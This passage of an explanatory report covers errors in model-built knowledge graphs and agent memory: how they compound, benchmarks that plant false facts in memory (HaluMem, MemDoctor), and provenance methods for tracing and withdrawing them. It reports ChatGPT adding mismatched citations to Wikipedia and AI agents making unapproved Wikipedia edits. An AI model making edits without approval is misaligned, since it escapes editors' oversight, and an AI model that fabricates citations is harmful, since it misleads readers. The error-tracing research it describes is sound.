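Random errors are fairly harmless because they have no pattern for a predictor to learn. If 1,000 birthplaces are wrong at random, the errors are spread across hundreds of towns. But if an extractor writes "born in" whenever a text says "lives in", its 1,000 errors follow a pattern, and a predictor may learn that people are born in the city where they work. Real errors are probably more like the second kind, since according to *Knowledge Graph Error Detection with Contrastive Confidence Adaption* (2023), they come mainly from confusion between similar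 meanings.

*Type Information-Assisted Self-Supervised Knowledge Graph Denoising* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of errors from a later version of NELL, the system that learned from its own facts. One triple has News Corporation controlling Murdoch, with Murdoch stored as a city. Another has Robert Iger controlling Disney, with Disney stored as a person. When the researchers used standard predictors to look for errors in this graph, several accepted nearly every triple because they had learned the mistakes along with the facts. DistMult, for example, rejected an average of 1.5 triples in a graph with more than 75,000 entities.

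*Sparsity and Noise* (Pujara, Augustine and Getoor, 2017) tested predictors on both real and random errors. For the real errors, it trained four predictors on candidate triples from NELL, of which only about 35% to 45% were right, and had them judge 4,500 facts that people had labelled. The predictors reached an F1 of 0.783. Keeping only the triples with the highest confidence scores from NELL's extractors reached 0.828, and a method that also applied the schema's rules reached 0.848.

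The same researchers then damaged a sample of Freebase at random. Corrupting triples did more harm than deleting them. But when 300,000 triples were already missing, adding new ones helped slightly even if 90% of the additions were corrupt. A predictor with too little data can apparently gain more from a few true facts than it loses from many random false ones. That may not hold for systematic errors. The NELL and Freebase results are also hard to compare, because NELL also had far fewer facts per entity. None of these studies trained the same predictor on real and random errors at the same error rate.

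The standard test can also reward systematic errors, because it scores predictors on triples held back from the same extracted graph, and those triples contain the extractor's own mistakes. A predictor that has learned to repeat a mistake gets credit for it, so a high score isn't evidence that the predictions are true. *KGCQual*, which proposes a measure of extraction quality, used this test on graphs from five older extraction programs. It reports that better extraction went with better prediction, with a rank correlation of −0.90 (a lower KGCQual score means better extraction). But the correlation was +0.40 in two of the three datasets, and each dataset had only four or five programs, so neither figure is strong evidence.

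Individual predictions can change even when the data stays the same and the average score stays nearly the same. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) compared repeated training runs of the same predictors on standard graphs. The mean reciprocal rank barely changed, but about 40% of the top-ranked predictions differed from one run to the next. A team that added its top-ranked predictions to its graph would therefore store a substantially different set of new facts each time it retrained the predictor, even without extraction errors.

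## Model-written facts that later models read and build on

A wrong fact in a graph can become evidence for new wrong facts. Suppose an assistant misses the "not" in "not allergic to penicillin" and stores (user, allergic to, penicillin). In a later session, a model reads this triple and, because amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, stores (user, must avoid, amoxicillin). A model in a third session then reads two triples that seem to support each other. If the user corrects the allergy triple, the amoxicillin triple stays in the graph unless something links it to the triple it came from.

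In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) describe the same loop for agents in general. An agent's actions and observations update its memory, the memory changes its picture of the situation, and that picture guides its next action. They warn that errors can accumulate over time. This follows from the design, but the design doesn't show how quickly errors accumulate.

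### How errors could build up

A small calculation gives a sense of scale. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real graph. Suppose a model makes a fresh mistake in a share e of the facts it stores, and a share a of new facts each rest on one stored fact. A new fact is wrong if the model makes a fresh mistake, or if it makes none but relies on a stored fact that is wrong. In the long run, the share of wrong facts, x, must satisfy

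x = e + (1 − e) × a × x

which gives

x = e / (1 − a(1 − e))

The table uses a fresh error rate of 5%. Its last two columns change one assumption each.

| Share of new facts that rest on stored ones | Long-run share wrong | If someone corrects half of the wrong facts before reuse | If each derived fact needs two stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 6.6% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 8.7% | 90% |

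If every new fact were built on a stored one, the formula would give 100%, because errors would keep entering and nothing would remove them. New facts taken directly from sources keep the share below 100%.

Errors take time to build up. Suppose the first round of facts comes only from sources and each later round builds on the one before. If half of the new facts rest on stored ones, the error share reaches 9% after three more rounds. If nine tenths do, it reaches 28% after ten more rounds and is still rising, so an early audit of such a graph would find a smaller share of errors than a later one.

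The formula assumes that a wrong stored fact always makes the fact derived from it wrong. A model may detect the error or reach the right conclusion anyway, which would lower the error rate. The formula also assumes that nobody corrects stored facts, that the rate of new errors stays the same, and that a model is as likely to rely on a wrong fact as on a right one. The error rate is much higher when a new fact depends on two stored facts, for the same reason that multi-hop questions are harder than simple ones.

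Correction has a large effect because it acts on every round. If someone corrects a share c of wrong facts before a model reuses them, the formula becomes

x = e / (1 − a(1 − e)(1 − c))

When c is one half, the worst case in the table drops from 34% to 8.7%. Correcting a fact after it has been reused helps less, because the correction doesn't fix the facts already derived from it.

### HaluMem: errors at each stage of an agent's memory

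In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that give language models long-term memory. They wrote conversations between an assistant and 20 virtual users, with about 1,500 rounds per user, and listed the facts a system should store or update after each session. Human reviewers checked more than half of the sessions and rated 95.7% correct. GPT-4o answered 3,467 questions using what each system had retrieved, and it also did the scoring.

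The conversations contain planted falsehoods. The assistant says something false about the user, such as the wrong name for a friend, and the user doesn't respond to it. A good system should ignore the claim. A system that stores it records the assistant's mistake as a fact about the user, which later models can then read and build on.

| System | Facts found | Stored memories that were accurate | Planted falsehoods ignored | Needed updates made | Answers right | Answers wrong or invented |
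|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% |
| Mem0, graph version | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 54.7% | 19.3% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% | 22.2% |
| Mem0, standard version | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 35.3% | 30.0% |

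Zep has no function that lists what it stored after a session, so it has no extraction scores. For most of the answers missing from the last two columns, the system lacked the necessary memory.

MemOS found the most facts but also stored more than half of the planted falsehoods. Memobase stored fewer than a fifth of them, probably because it stored little overall. When Chen and colleagues padded the conversations with irrelevant material, to about a million tokens per user, MemOS stored 71% of the falsehoods.

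Most update errors were omissions. No system made a wrong update in more than 1.2% of cases, but Chen and colleagues point out that this is partly because so few facts reached the update stage. If a system never stored a user's old job, it has nothing to replace when the user gets a new one. A missed update can also leave a fact in memory after it has stopped being true. The calculation above leaves out these outdated facts, so a real memory could become less accurate even if the model made no new mistakes.

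Chen and colleagues conclude that errors from extraction and updating carry over into the answers. The ranking in the table fits that conclusion, since MemOS found the most facts and gave the most right answers, while Memobase did worst on both. But this is weak evidence, because there are only six systems and they differ in many ways. The longer conversations provide better evidence. The standard version of Mem0 found only 3% of the facts in them, compared with 43% in the shorter ones, and its share of right answers fell from 53% to 28%.

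Zep, Supermemory and the graph version of Mem0 link memories in a graph, while Memobase and the standard version of Mem0 store text entries. MemOS stores both text and data from inside the model. Chen and colleagues argue that graphs are more prone to hallucination, because an update can change one node and leave its neighbours inconsistent. Their closest comparison, between the two versions of Mem0, hardly supports this. On shorter conversations, the two versions are within two points of each other on every measure in the table. On longer ones, the graph version gave more right answers (32% against 28%) but also more wrong ones (22% against 17%).

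HaluMem's conversations were fixed in advance, so it doesn't test how a system's wrong answer would affect what the user or assistant says next.

### MemDoctor: following a planted error to the answer

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, planted errors in an assistant's memory and tracked each one. The assistant stores its memory as text records with images attached, not as a graph. Each test started with a question the assistant had answered correctly. The researchers then altered the records behind the answer, let the rest of the conversation run and asked the question again. As a control, they repeated the run but only reordered the sentences in those records, without changing any facts.

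In 133 of these tests, the altered records stated a plausible wrong value. At the end of the conversation, 80% of these wrong values were still in memory. Some of the others probably disappeared when a later update restored the right fact. The system retrieved an altered record every time and gave a wrong answer in 45% of cases, compared with 2% in the control runs. In 97% of the wrong answers, it quoted an altered record as evidence.

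Removing a fact did less harm, leading to wrong answers in 28% of 130 tests, compared with 3% in the controls. The researchers detected no harm from adding distracting records while leaving the right evidence in place. This agrees with the small losses that Guo and colleagues measured when they added false paths to a graph.

Distortions raised the share of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when the memory held no other evidence of the fact, but by 10 points when another record or an image still supported the right answer. A graph that merges duplicate facts into one triple and discards the sources may therefore lose some protection against distortions, though Jiang and colleagues didn't test that.

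These figures also suggest that the 34% in the illustration is too high. The distortions had a net effect of 43% on answers. If a wrong stored fact spoiled the same share of the facts derived from it, the long-run error share would be about 8%. At 68%, it would be about 12%. Both estimates are rough because answering a question is not the same as deriving a fact, but they show that the 34% depends heavily on the assumption that errors always pass on to derived facts.

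Jiang and colleagues then had the model that built the memory look for its own errors. For each answer, the model listed the facts the question needed and looked for them in the retrieved records, then in the rest of the memory, then in earlier versions of the records. When it wasn't told whether its answer was right, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of the distortion cases, because the check compares the answer with the memory, and the memory supports the wrong answer. When told that an answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to its own reasoning, because the record it had quoted seemed sound. The researchers conclude that detecting errors stated consistently throughout a memory probably requires a signal from outside it.

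On ordinary questions with no planted errors, the method raised a small model's accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. It corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 right answers wrong. The researchers discarded each repair before the next question, so the test can't show whether keeping the repairs would improve later answers or introduce new errors.

A system in *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) does use an outside signal. A model writes wiki pages for later models to read, and after each batch the system checks the pages against their sources and one another. It repairs unsupported facts and contradictions, and turns recurring mistakes into rules for later prompts. Because repairs can introduce errors, it finishes with three rounds of fixes that alternate between ordinary code and a model. Checking pages against their sources could catch a distortion like those in *MemDoctor*, if the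 source is right.

### Model-written edits to Wikipedia and Wikidata

An error in one assistant's memory affects one user, but an error in Wikipedia or Wikidata can reach the many systems that use their facts. Wikimedia's *Wikidata MCP* describes official tools that now let language models query Wikidata directly. According to AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, AI platforms also rely on Wikipedia to answer questions, while human traffic to the site has dropped by 8%. With fewer human readers, fewer people will probably notice mistakes.

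Editors have documented model-written errors in Wikipedia articles. Polygnotus (2026), in *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited*, describes how ChatGPT adds PubMed identifiers (the numbers of papers in a medical database) that lead to unrelated papers. An article about a fish cites a 1975 paper on lorazepam and sexual disorders, and the list of Chicago's tallest buildings cites one on chloroplasts. Wiki Education, which trains new editors, reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that it spot-checked their citations to make sure they were real. That catches invented references, but mismatched ones have working links to real papers, so someone has to read the paper to catch them. Wiki Education advises never pasting chatbot output into an article.

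Errors also enter through translation. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes how translators for a group called OKA introduced errors by using chatbots. Editors decided to block any OKA translator who gets four warnings within six months for content that fails verification and then adds more. Other editors may then delete that translator's work without proving each error separately. This removes some correct text along with errors that nobody has found yet.

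Even an accurate rewrite can be harder for the next model to use. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports that retrieval-based question answering sometimes worked less well with texts processed by a language model than with the human originals. In some cases the rewriting model had merged separate facts into one sentence or replaced a key term, and the next model then misread the passage or failed to find it.

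English Wikipedia tightened its rules for AI-generated text on 20 March 2026. The new policy, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with some exceptions. The previous rule covered only new articles written from scratch, according to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. One exception lets editors use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. The policy does not cover triples in Wikidata.

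Enforcement is difficult because human and model prose can look alike. ACS's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* notes that editors need more than stylistic signs to impose sanctions under the policy. Bots need disclosure and community approval, but Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation found unapproved edits by AI agents in October 2026. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's cofounder, told AFP that agents could be useful for alerting editors to news they would otherwise miss, but that Wikipedia would not let agents edit directly. A person would then decide what gets stored, which raises c in the calculation above as long as that person checks the source instead of just approving the suggestion.

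In Wikidata, one wrong statement can also spread to many derived facts, with or without a language model. If someone places a class under the wrong parent, everything in that class inherits the mistake. In 2024, a small number of faulty statements had caused more than 10 million violations across 51 pairs of classes that should have no members in common, such as natural objects and artificial objects. Programs usually work out class memberships when they need them, so correcting a faulty statement removes all the violations that follow from it. If a model had stored each membership as a separate triple, the errors would remain after the correction.

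None of these cases traces a model-written error from an article or graph into a later model's output and back into storage. They document the writing and reading halves of this loop separately. Of the systems described so far, NELL comes closest to a measured full loop, but it predates large language models. GPTKB's recursive elicitation is a weaker example because it passes mainly names from one request to the next.

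### Circular confirmation

Circular confirmation occurs when two sources agree only because one copied the other. Suppose a model misreads a sentence and stores the false triple (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity) in a public graph. A chatbot answers a question from the graph, and a blogger publishes the answer. Another model then extracts the same triple from the blog for a second graph. An auditor who compares the two graphs finds that they agree, although both triples come from the same misread sentence.

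Formulas that combine confidence scores make this worse if they treat copies of a false fact as independent evidence. The fact then looks better supported each time a model reads it and writes it again, even though nobody has checked it. It may then pass a confidence cut-off that would have removed the original triple.

Copying can be hard to see when the copies look like separate works. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that SpaceXAI launched in October 2025, contains articles generated by the company's model, Grok, and others taken from Wikipedia, some almost word for word. A fact that appears in both encyclopedias may therefore have only one source. If Wikipedia later corrects it, Grokipedia may keep the old version, and the two will look like independent sources that disagree.

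Two sources can also share an error without either copying the other, as happened with NELL's "persistent cookies". Language models have a similar problem with Wikipedia. It has been an important source of training data, so a model that confirms a triple extracted from Wikipedia may only be repeating the article. The elicited graphs have the reverse problem, because their judges looked for support on the web. As more web pages contain model-written text, some of the evidence those judges find could come from the model they are checking, or from another one trained on similar data. The published scores for the GPTKB audits don't separate human-written from model-written evidence, so it is unknown how often this already happens there.

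## Tracing a fact back to its source

A program needs provenance, a record of where each triple came from and what depends on it, to find the amoxicillin triple that a model derived from the false penicillin allergy. An auditor can also use the record to read the original sentence. But the source may be false even if the record is accurate, and people don't always use the sources they have in front of them.

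### What a record should contain

| Part of the record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Source and exact passage | An auditor can compare the triple with the original words |
| Model and prompt version | A developer can find every triple from a faulty version |
| Date | A user can tell which of two conflicting triples is newer |
| Later edits | A developer can undo a false merge or a bad correction |
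| Triples it came from, and triples derived from it | A program can withdraw the consequences of a mistake |

The history of edits matters most after a merge. If a program has merged the two Maria Garcias into one node, an auditor can use the sources to separate their 40 facts, as long as each fact kept its own source link. In *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026), a language model only proposes changes, choosing from a fixed list of actions, and ordinary code then makes and logs each change.

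GPTKB 2.0 keeps a similar log of its identity decisions. In the web interface that Hu and colleagues built, a user can click on "The Big Apple" and see the prompt that led a model to match it to New York City. The prompt shows the triple that introduced the name, (Emerald City, contrasts with, The Big Apple), and the other candidates. A user who suspects a false merge can therefore check the information the model was given.

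### Attaching the record to a triple

The oldest way to attach a record to a statement is to give the statement an identifier and make it a node of its own, like the separate nodes for Marie Curie's two prizes. *EGT-KG* (2026) does this for scientific papers, making each relation a node that links to the two entities, the supporting text and that text's location in the document.

A variation creates a new relation for every statement, such as "worksFor_123", and attaches the record to that relation. OpenLink Software's *Introducing RDF 1.2 Support in Virtuoso* warns that a large dataset may contain millions of relations that occur only once, which complicates indexing and queries.

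A named graph groups triples under a name, and the provenance record is attached to that name. This saves space when one run of a model produces 10,000 triples, because the model version and date are stored only once. But all the triples in a graph share one record, so recording exact passages would take a separate graph for each passage. According to minutes from W3C (2025), the web standards body, the group updating RDF didn't want to reserve named graphs for provenance because people also use them for many other purposes.

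The group instead built on RDF-star, an earlier extension that lets one triple refer to another. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) defines the new version. The false triple about Einstein's Nobel Prize could look like this, with invented names for the source and model:

```
:record1 rdf:reifies <<( :Einstein :wonNobelPrizeFor :theoryOfRelativity )>> ;
    :passage "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity" ;
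    :source  :article12 ;
    :model   "extractor-4" ;
    :prompt  "version 3" ;
    :date    "2026-11-03" .
```

The first line links record1 to the triple inside the brackets, and the other lines describe record1. An auditor who opens the record can see that the model dropped the word "not". If a second article yields the same triple, the program adds record2 and keeps both records.

These lines add a record about the Einstein triple to the graph, but they don't assert the triple itself as a fact. To do that, a program also has to store the triple separately. A developer could therefore hold new triples as unasserted claims until someone has checked them, or keep a rejected triple on file so that the next extraction run doesn't add it again.

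The standard was not finished when W3C last reported on it. The central document became a Candidate Recommendation in April 2026, the stage at which W3C collects experience from working software. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Turtle*, which defines the notation in the example, was still a working draft in July. In mid-August, the group was still listing issues to resolve and setting up a place to collect implementation reports, according to minutes from W3C (2026). Even so, developers can already use the format in RDF4J, a widely used toolkit that documents its support in *RDF 1.2 Triple Terms and SPARQL 1.2*, and in OpenLink's Virtuoso database.

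Wikidata stores every claim as a statement with an identifier, optional references and a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. Editors can keep a discredited claim with its reference and mark it as deprecated. In *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs*, Vitali and Pasqual (2026) consider the ranks too coarse and informal, because each application has to interpret them for itself.

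### Which triples an answer depends on

A list of the triples behind an answer is not enough to show what happens when one of them turns out to be wrong. How-provenance also records how they combine. Suppose a graph contains these three triples:

- t1: (Albert Einstein, born in, Ulm)
- t2: (Ulm, located in, Germany)
- t3: (Albert Einstein, country of birth, Germany)

A program can work out that Einstein was born in Germany from t1 and t2 together, or from t3 alone. The provenance of the answer is

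(t1 and t2) or t3 = t1 × t2 + t3

Multiplication means the answer needs both triples, and addition means either side is enough. To test the answer, a program replaces each triple with 1 if it is still accepted and 0 if someone has withdrawn it.

| Withdrawn | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 × 1 + 1 = 2 | The answer has two derivations |
| t1 | 0 × 1 + 1 = 1 | The answer stands on t3 |
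| t1 and t3 | 0 × 1 + 0 = 0 | The answer falls |

An answer that falls has lost its support, which doesn't make it false. Einstein was born in Germany whatever the graph contains.

The formula also shows when seemingly independent derivations rely on the same fact. An answer with the provenance t1 × t2 + t1 × t4 has two derivations as well, but both fail if t1 is wrong.

### Deleting only what a mistake affected

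With this information, a developer can repair a graph without rebuilding it. Suppose a graph has 100,000 triples and the developer discovers that the model often dropped the word "not" when it used version 3 of the prompt. The developer searches the records and finds that 8,000 triples came from version 3. Of these, 5,000 were also extracted from a different passage with another version of the prompt, so they keep some support. The program deletes the other 3,000, sets them to 0 in every formula that contains them, and deletes each derived fact whose formula now comes to 0. Without records, the developer would have to check all 100,000 triples or rebuild the graph.

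The 5,000 surviving triples still need some caution. If the same model processed the other passages, it may have made the same mistake there, and the developer might do better to withdraw everything from that model. In the earlier example of circular confirmation, the blog that repeats the graph's error is harder to deal with. Its triple is recorded under a different source and survives the deletion, because nothing in the database shows that the blogger got the claim from a chatbot that drew on the graph.

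Circular derivations also need special treatment. If a model derived triple A from triple B and later derived B again from A, the two triples still support each other after their original source is removed. A program that deletes only unsupported triples would keep both. To avoid this, it has to trace every derivation back to a source outside the graph.

How-provenance is exact when a database query produces the answer, because the query uses specific triples and no others. When a language model writes a new fact after reading 20 triples, a program can record which ones were in the prompt but not which ones the model relied on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what AI agents do, distinguishes what influenced a result from what supports it. For example, a false memory can cause an agent's action without supporting it. The survey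 treats the link between a piece of text and a claim as only a candidate if nobody has recorded whether the text supports the claim.

To correct an assistant's memory, the program can delete every fact that had the false triple in its prompt, which removes many sound facts, or only those for which the model cited that triple, which may miss some affected facts. Deleting too much seems safer for medical facts, if the program can extract them again from the original conversations. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets that Wang and colleagues catalogued tests the whole chain from source to final result, so there is little evidence on how well either option works.

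### GraphRAGProv: from an answer to the quoted words

*GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) combines these ideas in a working system. A language model extracts triples from a passage and supplies a quotation for each triple's subject, relation and object. Ordinary code then searches the passage for the quotations and records their exact positions. If it can't find one, it prompts the model for a correction. If the quotation still doesn't match, the system doesn't accept it as exact evidence. Identical triples from different passages keep separate identifiers.

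A model translates each question into SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF, and the database runs the query. The system returns the result as the answer, without having a language model rewrite it or falling back on searching the text. A second program rewrites the query so that it also returns the how-provenance formula. A user can click on any triple in the formula and see the quoted words highlighted in the source.

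El Amrani and Galárraga tested this on 200 questions from each of two multi-hop benchmarks, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Stage reached | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 |
| Query ran | 200 | 198 |
| Query returned an answer | 193 | 134 |
| Complete trace from answer to quoted text | 193 | 118 |

All 311 complete traces passed the checks, meaning that every triple in them led to matching words at the recorded position. The checks don't test whether those words support the triple. The conditions were also very favourable, because the model had the question, the expected answer and the reasoning behind it while building the graph and writing the query, and it received only the relevant passages. Even so, about a third of the MuSiQue questions got no answer. A system without that help would probably do worse.

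The individual cases are more informative than the totals. When asked which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* comes from, the system correctly answered India, but it cited the word "Indian" from a passage where it describes the film. In another case, the system used two well-supported triples to give the correct year that the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* closed, but the query never established that this company had published the game. A third question, about the birth date of a man's father, got no answer because the graph had two nodes for the father, one with the date and the other with the family relationship. An empty result has no provenance, so the researchers found this false split only by examining the graph.

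As the film example shows, all three quotations can be real even if the passage doesn't connect them the way the triple does. This is the main weakness of checking quotations one part at a time. The sentence about Einstein's Nobel Prize contains "Einstein", "win the Nobel Prize for" and "theory of relativity", so the false triple could pass. Requiring one continuous quotation would at least show an auditor the word "not". El Amrani and Galárraga don't report how many of the 311 traces have problems like these.

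### True attributions of false claims

A quotation can also support a triple perfectly when the source itself is wrong. Vitali and Pasqual study statements of the form "according to X, something is the case" and point out that the attribution and the claim can be right or wrong independently:

| Statement | Is the attribution right? | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|---|
| According to Vasari, Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa* | Yes | Yes |
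| According to Vasari, Picasso painted *Guernica* | No, Vasari died in 1574 | Yes |
| According to Archbishop Ussher, the Earth was created in 4004 BC | Yes | No |
| According to Einstein, the Earth was created in 4004 BC | No | No |

Most provenance formats record which source made a claim without marking the claim as true or false. Vitali and Pasqual argue that this discards useful information, because "X proves" commits a source to much more than "X supposes". Their framework, called DEC, groups statements by source and by the attitude the verb expresses, such as belief, knowledge or conjecture. A program can draw conclusions within a group, while rules control which claims may be added to a central set of accepted facts. The painting *Salvator Mundi*, for example, has an attribution to Leonardo and at least six rival theories. DEC can store them all without treating the graph as contradictory,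 and the researchers have built a prototype that detects such disagreements.

The framework also deals with a side effect of entity resolution. Lois Lane can believe that Superman can fly without believing that Clark Kent can, although they are the same person. In RDF 1.2, a name inside an attributed triple refers to the same thing as it does elsewhere, so a program that has merged the two names could attribute to her a belief she doesn't hold. Similarly, if a newspaper wrote about "the suspect" before anyone had identified him, a program could attribute to it a claim about a named man. This is another reason to store the exact passage with the triple.

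DEC can preserve part of what a bare triple loses, but only if the extractor records the right verb. In the earlier sentence about ACE inhibitors, Lee's team "reported" that the drugs "may" slow kidney disease. If the model records that the team "proved" this, it would store a tentative claim as an accepted fact, with a correct reference attached.

### Adding references afterwards

Many existing graphs have no sources to record. The triples in GPTKB 2.0 have no references, only a log of how each one entered the graph. A user can see that GPT-5.1 produced a triple when the program prompted it about Munich, but that is no reason to believe the triple. Hu and colleagues consider adding references later possible but hard at this scale. Cost is one obstacle. The graph cost $6,992 to build, or about $0.0002 per triple. If finding and checking a source cost even a tenth of a cent per triple, the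 total would be over $38,000, more than five times the cost of building the graph.

Asking a model to name its sources from memory would be cheaper, but the results are poor. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) classified 24,518 responses to requests for a reference:

| Outcome | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Real paper with at least one correct identifier | 30.9% |
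| Real paper with no correct identifier | 12.0% |
| Title not found in the search | 55.4% |
| Model declined to give a reference | 1.7% |

These totals cover models of different ages. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports better references when a recent model spends more effort on reasoning. But the table's categories cover only whether the paper exists and has the right identifier. ChatGPT's citations in the list of Chicago's tallest buildings, which included a paper on chloroplasts, would have counted as partial matches at worst because the papers were real.

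A more reliable method finds a document first and then checks whether it supports the triple. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) describes two ways to do this for Wikidata, by searching the web or by following the references in the Wikipedia articles linked to an entry. Both can find evidence for a statement, but they don't show where the statement originally came from. If a source found this way turns out to be wrong, deleting every triple that cites it could remove facts that came from a better source.

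When a developer still has the source text but didn't record which passages the facts came from, a program can search for them. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) splits a text into blocks, ranks them by relevance and looks for the smallest group of top-ranked blocks from which the model gives the same answer. One version halves the range at each step, so a text of 1,024 blocks takes at most ten requests to the model. The search finds text that is enough for the model to repeat its answer, even if the answer is wrong. Given only the sentence about Einstein's prize, a model that dropped the "not" the first time may well drop it again, and the program would then report that sentence as the provenance. A person can still check the answer by reading the sentence.

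A program that stores the source passage when it extracts a fact doesn't need to search for that passage later. The BlackRock graph of company filings was built this way, and a model judge found support for 97% of its nodes and triples.

### Records lost in copying and what they cost to keep

Provenance can disappear when a graph moves to another system. If an export program copies only the plain triples, the result is still a valid graph in every version of RDF, and nothing in it shows that the provenance records are missing. W3C suggests that a server dealing with older software can re-encode the new structures in a simpler form, refuse the request or send the new format anyway. Re-encoding keeps the records if the receiving program can read the encoding. Moving to a labelled property graph, the other common format, is harder. In RDF 1.2 one record can cover several triples, and according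 to the 2025 minutes, property graphs have no counterpart to this.

Merging can also destroy provenance records. An RDF graph is a set, so two identical triples become one. Their records survive if each has its own identifier, but a program that keeps only the latest record reduces t1 × t2 + t3 to either t1 × t2 or t3. A later deletion could then remove an answer that still had good support.

There are few measurements of how much storage these records need, but the Einstein example allows a rough estimate. Its record takes six triples, so adding a record of that size for every triple in GPTKB 2.0 would add about 231 million triples to the existing 38 million. Storing the model, prompt and date once per run, with one link to them from each record, would reduce the addition to about 154 million. The quoted passages would take more space, though triples from the same passage can share one copy.

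A record can also be wrong because someone changed it. Wang and colleagues found that few systems report any protection that would reveal tampering. This matters for audits where the system's developer also keeps its records.

### Whether readers use the sources

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested in *PaperTrail* whether more detailed provenance changes how people behave. They asked 26 NASA researchers and engineers to edit two drafts that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. Participants could question a chatbot about the papers. For one draft, they could click on a sentence in the chatbot's answer to see the source passage. For the other, the PaperTrail interface split the answer into separate claims, matched them to claims and evidence in the papers, and marked any that lacked support. It also listed claims from the papers that the answer had left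 out.

| Measure | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The drops in trust and usability were statistically significant, but the differences in reliance and confidence were not. Participants trusted the model less but left about as much of its text unchanged. More than half mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per draft, and several complained that the system was slow. One wrote that the lack of time had led to more dependence on the AI and less checking.

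The study has limits as evidence about knowledge graphs. It used answers about four papers, and both versions gave access to sources, so it doesn't show what happens when people have no provenance. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite earlier work in which sources did reduce reliance on wrong answers. The study measured how many words each participant changed, not whether the changes corrected errors, and a careful reader might check a passage and rightly leave it alone. The sample is also small because the researchers excluded 12 of the 38 participants, for reasons such as rushing through the tasks or delays that kept them from using the system properly.

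The result is still a reason not to rely on readers to catch errors just because every triple has a link to its source. These participants were experienced researchers with a short text and four papers. Someone who gets an answer from a graph with millions of triples has less reason to open the sources, and a program that reads the graph will open them only if a developer built in that step.

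## Checking facts before and after they are stored

Since few readers open the sources, most errors stay in a graph unless a program or a person looks for them. A developer can check a new triple against the schema, its source and the facts already stored, and have people review some of the triples later. Automatic checks can also reject true facts. In one test, a model judging facts from memory rejected 82% of the false ones and 48% of the true ones.

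| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Schema rules | Wrong types, as in (Ulm, born in, Albert Einstein) | False triples with the right types |
| A verifier that reads the source | A dropped "not", a reversed relation, an added detail | Errors in the source itself |
| Comparison with stored facts | A second birth year for the same person | Errors about entities that are new to the graph |
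| Human review | Any of these, given good evidence | Errors in triples that nobody selects for review |

These checks look only at triples that a model has written, so none of them finds a fact that the model left out.

### Schema rules and rare patterns

Schema checks take very little computation because ordinary code can run them, but a triple naming the wrong spouse or congressional district would still pass. None of the studies described here measured what share of wrong triples these checks catch.

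The *MemGraphRAG* system derives its rules from the text instead of using a fixed schema. A model assigns each triple a pattern, such as (drug, treats, disease). The program admits a triple only after its pattern has appeared a set number of times. In a medical example, it admits (Osimertinib, treats, NSCLC), which links a drug to a type of lung cancer, and holds back (Patient, prefers, Tea).

In a preliminary test, the researchers filtered out 40% of low-frequency triples, and answer accuracy rose from 64.85% to 65.28%. On 1,000 questions, that would be about four more right answers, so the gain could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the questions didn't need those triples than that the triples were false. The filter seems to matter more in the complete system, where removing it lowered accuracy by about 2 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 2.5 points on medical questions.

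The frequency of a pattern is a poor guide to whether a fact is true. A mistake that a model makes regularly creates a common pattern, and an invented treatment fits the pattern (drug, treats, disease) as well as a real one. A filter based on frequency could also hold back a rare but important warning, such as one that a drug harms a fetus.

### Verifiers that read the source

A verifier could catch the false triple about Einstein's Nobel Prize, because the source sentence contains the word "not". In the audit experiment by Lin and colleagues, the verifier's input contained the document, the list of relations and one triple. The input left out the extractor's confidence and the sentences the extractor cited as evidence, so neither could influence the result. The verifier's output was a yes or no and a probability.

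A verifier doesn't catch mistakes in the source itself. It also can't identify which of two Maria Garcias a passage refers to if the passage gives only the name.

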